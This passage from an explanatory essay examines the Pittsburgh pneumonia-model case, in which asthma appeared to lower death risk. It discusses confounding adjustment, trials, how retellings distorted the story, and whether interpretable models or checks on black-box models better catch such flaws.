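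Doctors who use a model sometimes lack a factor that researchers need for the adjustment. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) proposes a procedure for models that, for practical or ethical reasons, can use only some of these factors. In the example, the researchers could use severity to calculate the 25 percent and then give that figure for any asthmatic whose severity is unknown. The model would be less precise, but the doctors' selection of patients would no longer make staying at home look safer than it is.

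*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) extends these methods to longer courses of treatment. Its subject is disease prevention, where a doctor may consider statins, blood-pressure drugs, diet and exercise, and may revisit the decision repeatedly. Deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient is simpler, with two main options and an outcome within weeks. The obstacle there is finding comparable patients who received each option.

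### When there are too few patients at home

The weighted estimate of 25 percent depends heavily on the 100 sicker asthmatics who went home. Their death rate of 45 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If only five had gone home, each would represent 200 people, and one more or one fewer death would change the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. If none had gone home, researchers would have to guess the risk from the milder patients or limit the model to patients whom doctors sometimes send home.

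The MedisGroups data fail the overlap condition completely, so no adjustment could have repaired them. Even the PORT data probably contained few asthmatics who were quite ill and still went home.

Better adjustment also reduces overlap, because the more precisely researchers describe each patient, the fewer comparable patients they will find who received the other treatment.

### When the data leave something out

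Researchers cannot prove from the data that they have recorded every important factor, but they can test how much an omission would matter. Suppose that nobody had recorded severity for the 2,000 asthmatics. The data would show that 40 percent went home, of whom 10 percent died. Let $k$ be how many times likelier the admitted patients would have been to die at home than those who actually went home. The risk if everyone went home is then

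$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times k \times 10\%$$

This gives 10 percent if $k$ is 1, 16 percent if $k$ is 2, and the true 25 percent if $k$ is 3.5. Doctors can say which values of $k$ they find believable, even if they don't know the right one.

Knowing the direction of the error also lets us put a lower bound on the benefit of admission. If doctors tended to admit the sicker asthmatics, the risk at home is at least 10 percent and the risk in hospital is at most the observed 6.5 percent, so admission would lower the risk by at least 3.5 percentage points. This bound is far below the true 20 points, but it would be enough to reject a model that ranked asthmatics as the patients least in need of admission.

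*Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* calls for such sensitivity analyses, along with replication and falsification tests, before clinicians rely on an association to choose a treatment. A falsification test looks for an effect where there should be none. If admission for pneumonia seemed to prevent deaths in car accidents a year later, researchers would suspect that the admitted patients still differed in some way from those who weren't admitted.

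The finished model is also harder to test than an ordinary one because, as Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) point out in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, nobody observes every patient's outcome under every treatment. In the example, an accurate prediction of a 25 percent risk of death would look badly wrong because only 10 percent of the patients sent home died. The researchers would have to reweight the test patients as they did the training patients, and an unrecorded factor could then bias both the model and its test in the same direction.

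Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that a clinical prediction model aims to estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, whether or not the predictors cause it. That is a fair defence of models used to inform patients or plan care, but not of models used to decide who stays in hospital.

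### Testing the decision aid itself

Even a good estimate of risk may not improve care, since doctors can ignore or misread it. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that high accuracy, even in new patients, does not show that a model is valuable for treatment decisions. Van Geloven's group recommended in 2024 that the final test be a trial that randomly assigns hospitals either to use the model or to carry on as before, then compares their patients' outcomes. Assigning whole hospitals prevents doctors from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group.

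The 2005 Pittsburgh paper cited a trial of this kind to support its home-treatment assumption. Marrie, Lau and colleagues published the trial in 2000 as *A controlled trial of a critical pathway for treatment of community-acquired pneumonia*. According to an appraisal by Chessman, it randomized 20 Canadian hospitals and followed 1,743 patients for six weeks. The intervention hospitals used the Pneumonia Severity Index to guide admission. They also gave the antibiotic levofloxacin and followed guidelines on when to switch patients to tablets and discharge them.

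The pathway hospitals admitted 31 percent of their low-risk patients, compared with 49 percent at the other hospitals. The pathway hospitals also used an average of 4.4 bed days per patient, compared with 6.1 at the others. Marrie and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths, complications, readmissions or quality of life.

This is much stronger evidence than a high AUC, because the hospitals sent more people home. But the trial tested the whole pathway, which included an antibiotic and discharge guidelines that probably account for some of the saved bed days. The drop in low-risk admissions is the most direct evidence about the index.

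The trial provides less evidence about asthma. The index gives no points for asthma, so no hospital in the trial used a model that treated it as protective. The trial also excluded anyone taking more than 10 milligrams a day of prednisone, a steroid that some people with severe asthma take. It probably included few asthmatics overall. If asthma was as common as in Terraneo and colleagues' study, about 60 patients across the two groups had it.

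A trial would have to be very large to detect harm to low-risk asthmatics. If sending them home raised their risk of death from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, researchers would need about 1,550 asthmatics in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. At the same rate of asthma, they would have to enrol about 90,000 pneumonia patients, and more if they randomized whole hospitals.

Hospitals that already use a risk model have a cheaper option, called regression discontinuity. If a hospital sends home patients with a predicted risk below 1 percent, those at 0.9 and 1.1 percent are nearly alike but mostly receive different care, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is evidence of the care's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models and cut-offs that change as new patients arrive, by calculating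 the risk score each patient would have received from earlier versions of the model.

The comparison applies only to patients near the cut-off, and it requires putting the model into use first. If the model had learned the asthma rule, that would mean sending some asthmatics home to find out whether that was safe.

Many risk models are never tested in either way. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding intolerance in critically ill patients*, a 2026 review of models that predict which intensive-care patients will not tolerate tube feeding, found that the models predicted acceptably or better. None of the included studies had formally evaluated whether acting on the predictions improved patients' outcomes.

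## Does the case show that medical models should be interpretable?

The Pittsburgh case became a standard argument for interpretable models, meaning models whose full workings a person can read, largely because people have to notice an asthma term before they can repair it. The case supports reading a model before using it on patients, especially when a readable model is about as accurate as the alternatives. It gives weaker support to the claim that hospitals should never use a model they can't read. Simple tests on the neural network could probably have found the asthma pattern too, and people can read a model and still miss its flaws.

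### How the story spread

In the 2015 account by Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced a rule that asthmatics were less likely to die, the team inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and nobody used the network on patients. Many retellings change at least one of these points.

Caruana told the story in talks as a warning about accuracy. His August 2017 slides begin with an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and an AUC of 0.95. He argues that it isn't safe to use on real patients until a human expert can understand and edit it, and the pneumonia project is his main evidence. He also extends the lesson to bias by race, gender and social class, and calls putting humans in the loop the "only solution", but these are broad claims to rest on one project.

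*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a different point, that a model can stop being right once people act on it. If doctors gave asthmatics less aggressive care because of the predictions, those predictions would become wrong. This account is accurate but very short, and it leaves out the rule learner and the network, so a reader would not learn from it that readability had played any part.

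Many doctors probably came across the case in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a 2017 commentary by Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini in the medical journal JAMA, which at least 766 users of X shared. Its wording suggests that hospitals used the predictions to decide where to treat the 14,199 patients, but hospitals had treated all of them as inpatients years before anyone trained the models. It also describes the researchers as ruling out that asthma protects patients, though the 2015 paper reports no test of this. Cabitza and colleagues claim that only the model with explicit rules allowed anyone to trace the problem, although the logistic regression's asthma weight was just as easy to read.

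The JAMA article does add valuable data on death rates, which Cabitza and colleagues put at 5.4 percent for patients with asthma and 11.3 percent for the rest. They thank Caruana for sharing unpublished results, so these figures probably came from him. If the figures cover the whole database, where 10.86 percent of patients died, roughly 1,000 patients had asthma and between 50 and 65 of them died.

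At these rates, asthmatics' odds of death were about 55 percent lower than other patients'. In the additive model, which adjusts for age and the other recorded features, they were only 20 percent lower. The adjustment removes almost three-quarters of the gap on the log-odds scale. Good care in the first 48 hours could still account for some of the part removed, but much of the gap probably comes from asthmatics being younger and less ill. The JAMA article attributes all of it to intensive care.

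The press simplified the case further. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, sending asthmatics to intensive care was "hospital policy", and it worked so well that they "almost never" developed severe complications. The data came from 78 hospitals, with no sign of a common policy. The models predicted deaths, not complications, and more than one asthmatic in 20 died. The American Mathematical Society's blog post *Shedding light on AI’s black boxes* (2017) described Caruana as one of the "AI detectives" trying to make black-box systems transparent.

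The most vivid version of the story is in Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular book on machine learning and human values, which draws on Caruana's recollections. Christian writes that Richard Ambrosino, the first author of the 1995 paper on rules, found the rule one night and took it to Caruana. In the book, the rule also includes advice to treat asthmatics as outpatients. The program's rules predicted only outcomes or levels of risk, so the treatment advice must come from how the team meant to use the predictions.

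Christian then describes Caruana's shock, twenty years later, when the new model linked chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 with lower risk. Christian attributes all three to more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues only suspected this for chest pain, and they thought the drop in risk after 100 was probably not real. A summary of the book on the forum LessWrong departs further from the research by listing "the neural net that thought asthma reduced the risk of pneumonia". Nobody had observed this in the network, and the pattern concerned dying of pneumonia, not catching it.

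Researchers' retellings tend to be closer to the source but can still mislead. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says the team avoided the danger by choosing to "deploy" a logistic regression. According to the 2015 account, the logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, so switching to it would not have protected patients until someone changed the asthma weight.

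Most of these changes make the case look stronger than it is. A network that was found to be endangering patients would be much better evidence against networks than one the team set aside because they suspected it might be dangerous.

### The argument for readable models

Without the embellishments, the advocates' argument has four steps:

1. The models passed the usual test. They ranked new patients well, and the asthma pattern did not hurt their accuracy because it held among those patients too.
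2. People found the pattern by reading the rules.
3. The neural network learned from the same data, so it probably contained the pattern as well, and it may have contained others that nobody knew to look for.
4. A hospital cannot repair flaws it doesn't know about, so it should use a model it can read, even if that model is somewhat less accurate.

The first step is well supported. The second depends on Caruana's memory of the 1990s, but the 2015 model shows that a readable model can display the pattern. The third is plausible, and chest pain is a good candidate for a second flaw that the team had missed. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which depends on how much accuracy the hospital gives up, how many flaws people find by reading the model, and whether they could find the same flaws in another way.

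Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the fullest case for giving up black boxes, without using the asthma story. She argues that doing so often sacrifices no accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well. She reasons that limited data allow many different models to fit almost equally well, and that a large collection of such models probably includes a readable one. The Pittsburgh comparisons, in which readable models nearly matched the networks, fit this description.

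Rudin adds that interpreting a model can help make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results improved the predictions much more, because it helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. The heart-rate curve in the 2015 pneumonia model led to a similar discovery about missing values. Correcting the asthma term, however, would lower measured accuracy on inpatients, because the pattern is real among them.

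She also argues that doctors often have to combine a model's prediction with something they know that is not in the database, which is particularly relevant to the admission decision. A doctor using the Pneumonia Severity Index can see that it gives no points for asthma and can allow for asthma separately. If a network takes asthma into account in some unknown way, the doctor can't tell whether to adjust for it further.

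Long lists of inputs also lead to more typing errors. Rudin calculates that if people make mistakes in 1 percent of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. At that rate, about 86 percent of forms would contain an error with the 2005 network's 196 variables, compared with 20 percent with the 22 variables in the rules. This is an argument for small models more than for interpretable ones, and it would matter less if the data came straight from electronic records.

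Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. This version would have been easy to apply in Pittsburgh, where the team published such a comparison. Rudin's proposal would have led to an argument about whether the rule-based model's slightly lower AUC counted as equal performance.

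The choice is harder for medical images. Rudin accepts that neural networks have major advantages in computer vision, and that it is much less clear what a readable model would look like there. Her group has built networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. But the pneumonia project used 46 named variables, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting on a readable model for X-rays.

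### What readers can miss

The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors believe. A careful reader would probably miss a harmful pattern that fits medical opinion. For example, a model might rate a condition as dangerous but underestimate the danger because treatment has partly hidden it.

Advocates can reply that a partial check is better than none, and that later readers who know more can still examine a readable model. This reply is fair, but it weakens the fourth step, because after reading the model the hospital would know only about the surprising flaws.

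The chest-pain pattern, which the readable rules of the 1990s did not reveal, complicates the arguments of both sides. Caruana treats it as a further reason to distrust the old network. A critic could answer that the team had a readable model for years and learned about only one of the problems from it.

Both are partly right, because the rules had two possible uses. One was to predict risk for patients, and because the rules didn't include one for chest pain, they made no direct use of it and had no such flaw for a reader to find. The other was to show what the network might have learned, and for that the rules were incomplete. Reading one model is therefore a poor way to check another. An additive model is a better guide to the data than a list of rules because it has a term for every feature, but it can't show everything a network might learn either.

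A model's size also limits how well people can read it. Lipton argues that linear models, rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a person might find a compact neural network easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. The 1997 rule-based models had up to 427 rules each, which is fairly close to unwieldy. Someone could check each rule separately, as the team apparently did, and still be unable to work out what the rules together would predict for a patient.

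Even a single weight can be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, a model may link flu vaccination with either higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The asthma effect also depends on the other variables, falling from a 55 percent reduction in the odds before adjustment to 20 percent after. If the database had recorded the severity of illness better, the effect might have disappeared or changed sign. Readers would then have found nothing odd, even though the model would still have contained no information about asthmatics treated at home.

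### Is readability the right remedy?

Some critics think the problem was what the models were trained to predict, rather than the kind of model used. The models predicted death among treated inpatients, but the admission decision depended on patients' risk if they were sent home. An interpretable model trained on the same outcomes would have the same fault. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) credits the interpretable model with letting the team avoid the danger, but it also attributes the fault to the training outcomes, which did not represent medical risk.

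The usual reply is that the team learned the question was wrong by reading the rule. If Caruana's account is right, this is true of asthma. But the project's 1995 and 1997 papers had already stated the home-treatment assumption without mentioning the asthma rule. Anyone who asked how hospitals had treated the patients in the database could have seen the problem before training a model. They might not have thought of asthma, though, and a concrete example is harder to dismiss than a general assumption.

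The rule also didn't show why asthma was linked to survival. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) points out that the link was readable but seemed strange until someone mentioned intensive care. The survey suggests that a better model would include a variable for intensive care, so that it could show that asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers risk.

A variable for intensive care would not have helped much with deciding whom to admit, because a patient who has just reached the emergency department hasn't yet been to intensive care. The variable also might not have had the effect predicted in the survey. Hospitals send their sickest patients to intensive care, so the model could easily have learned that intensive care raises the risk of death. Even with a more readable model, the team would still have needed people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

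A more radical objection is that hospitals should judge a model by its results. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors often rely on treatments nobody fully understands, and argues that careful testing can matter more than explanation. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as safety or fairness, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. Even Cabitza and colleagues, who worried about black boxes, concluded that a decision aid should have to improve patients' outcomes compared with usual care.

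"Results" here has to mean patients' outcomes after doctors start using the model, because accuracy on old records did not reveal the asthma rule. A trial would measure those outcomes, but it would expose a flaw like the asthma rule only after some patients had been sent home because of it. If someone can find such a flaw first by reading the model for an hour, it seems reckless not to. A trial is still necessary to find the flaws that nobody notices when reading the model.

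### Could the team have checked the network?

The third step of the argument goes too far in assuming that the network's other flaws can't be known. Researchers could change every feature in turn, not just asthma, and compare the network's predictions, without suspecting any feature beforehand. Changing each of the 46 features once for all 14,199 patients takes about 650,000 extra predictions, which a modern computer can easily make.

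The test has two weaknesses. If the network's predictions for asthmatics depend partly on their wheezing, changing only the asthma entry will understate the problem. Changing features one at a time can also miss a flaw that affects only patients with a particular combination of features. Even if all 46 features were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 70 trillion combinations to test.

The additive model has an advantage over a neural network because a reader can check everything it does by going through its 56 terms. None of them involves more than two features, so the model can't contain a special rule for, say, elderly diabetic women with asthma. Testing a network shows only its predictions for the patients, and the changes to their data, that the tester tried.

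Other methods try to explain a network's predictions automatically. LIME, one of the best known, makes slightly altered copies of a patient's record, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay, who helped build a deep-learning model of breast-cancer risk, calls the black-box problem "a myth", partly because such methods exist.

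Rudin's main objection is that these explanations come from a second model, which can't match the first one everywhere. If the second model agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. It may also reach the same predictions from different features. An explanation could attribute a prediction to race when the original model had used age and criminal history, because the three are correlated. In the pneumonia data, an explanation could likewise attribute a prediction to asthma when the network had used wheezing, or the reverse.

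This is a good reason not to trust a single explanation, but it applies less to the simple test above, which uses the network's own predictions. Rudin's own example also suggests that rough methods can be enough. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's illness. She writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", but the researchers did notice it in the neural network.

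Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt automatic explanations. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three deep-learning models for detecting lung cancer in CT scans. The correlations between their predictions were above 0.99, but those between their LIME explanations were below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on different parts of the scans. If so, models with the same accuracy can have quite different flaws, as the advocates fear. But LIME's explanations may have been unreliable, and a study with only one explanation method can't separate the two possibilities.

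In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's doubts about explaining individual predictions. However, they recommend validating black-box models thoroughly, whereas she recommends replacing them.

### Do people find flaws in models they can read?

The argument for readable models depends on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes. People often fail to catch a computer's mistakes when they see only its answer. Cabitza and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 hospital doctors in training interpreted heart tracings. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent when the tracings came with a wrong computer diagnosis. In another study, the more skilled of 50 mammogram readers detected 14 percent fewer cancers on difficult images that a computer had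 marked.

Showing people the model's workings does not reliably solve this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box, but everyone got the same predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. But those who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

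The participants were members of the public, and they were looking for bad predictions rather than bad weights in the model. Doctors with an afternoon to go through a list of rules might do much better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more transparency always means fewer missed errors.

Professionals have trouble too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two tools for finding problems in models. One was the software for the kind of additive model that Caruana's team had used on the pneumonia data, and Caruana was a co-author of the study. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed.

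The experiment closest to the asthma case used the Pittsburgh project's outpatient and inpatient data. In *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on 1,601 of the 2,287 PORT patients to predict dire outcomes. They picked 40 of the remaining patients, half of whom had a dire outcome, and used LIME to list the six features that mattered most to each prediction. Three physicians reviewed every case and marked whether they agreed with each feature's direction and weight.

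For 10 of the 40 patients, the researchers faked the explanation by replacing the six most important features with the six least important. The physicians knew that some explanations were fake, but not which ones. The table shows how often a majority of the physicians agreed with a feature.

| | Real explanations | Fabricated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a dire outcome | 81% | 27% |
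| Patients without one | 76% | 77% |
| All patients | 78% | 52% |

Tajgardoon and colleagues took the overall difference as evidence that physicians can tell valid explanations from invalid ones. The rows show that physicians did so only for patients who did badly. For patients who did well, they accepted fake reasons as readily as real ones, perhaps because almost any normal test result sounds like a good reason to expect a recovery. This is based on only five fabricated cases, but it is worrying for the admission decision, where the dangerous mistake is to wrongly believe a patient is at low risk.

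One feature, headache, did surprise the physicians. It appeared in all 30 real explanations, though standard pneumonia scores don't use it. The three physicians differed about it, but the paper's counts imply that a majority rejected it in nearly every case, since leaving it out raised agreement from 78 to 93 percent. The researchers suggested that headache might be a real predictor in their local data. As with asthma, the physicians could see that the pattern was odd, but they couldn't tell from the explanation whether it was real or safe to act on.

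The study did not test whether physicians can find a flaw like the asthma rule. The researchers used only confident predictions that had proved correct, and they told the physicians each patient's outcome. Asthma was not among the 41 variables. The fake explanations misdescribed a sound model, which differs from the Pittsburgh case, where doctors reportedly saw an accurate description of a dangerous model. A physician who marked "disagree" could have meant that the explanation was wrong or that the model was, and the study could not distinguish the two.

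In a direct test, researchers would plant the same flaws in an additive model and a neural network, give doctors graphs of the additive model and a tool for changing patients' records in the network, and count the flaws the doctors find in each. Liu and Yang's 2026 audit came close, but it used GPT-6 Astra instead of doctors. If doctors with such help can find real flaws in a network as reliably as GPT-6 Astra found the planted ones, hospitals will have less reason to reject a network just because nobody can read it.
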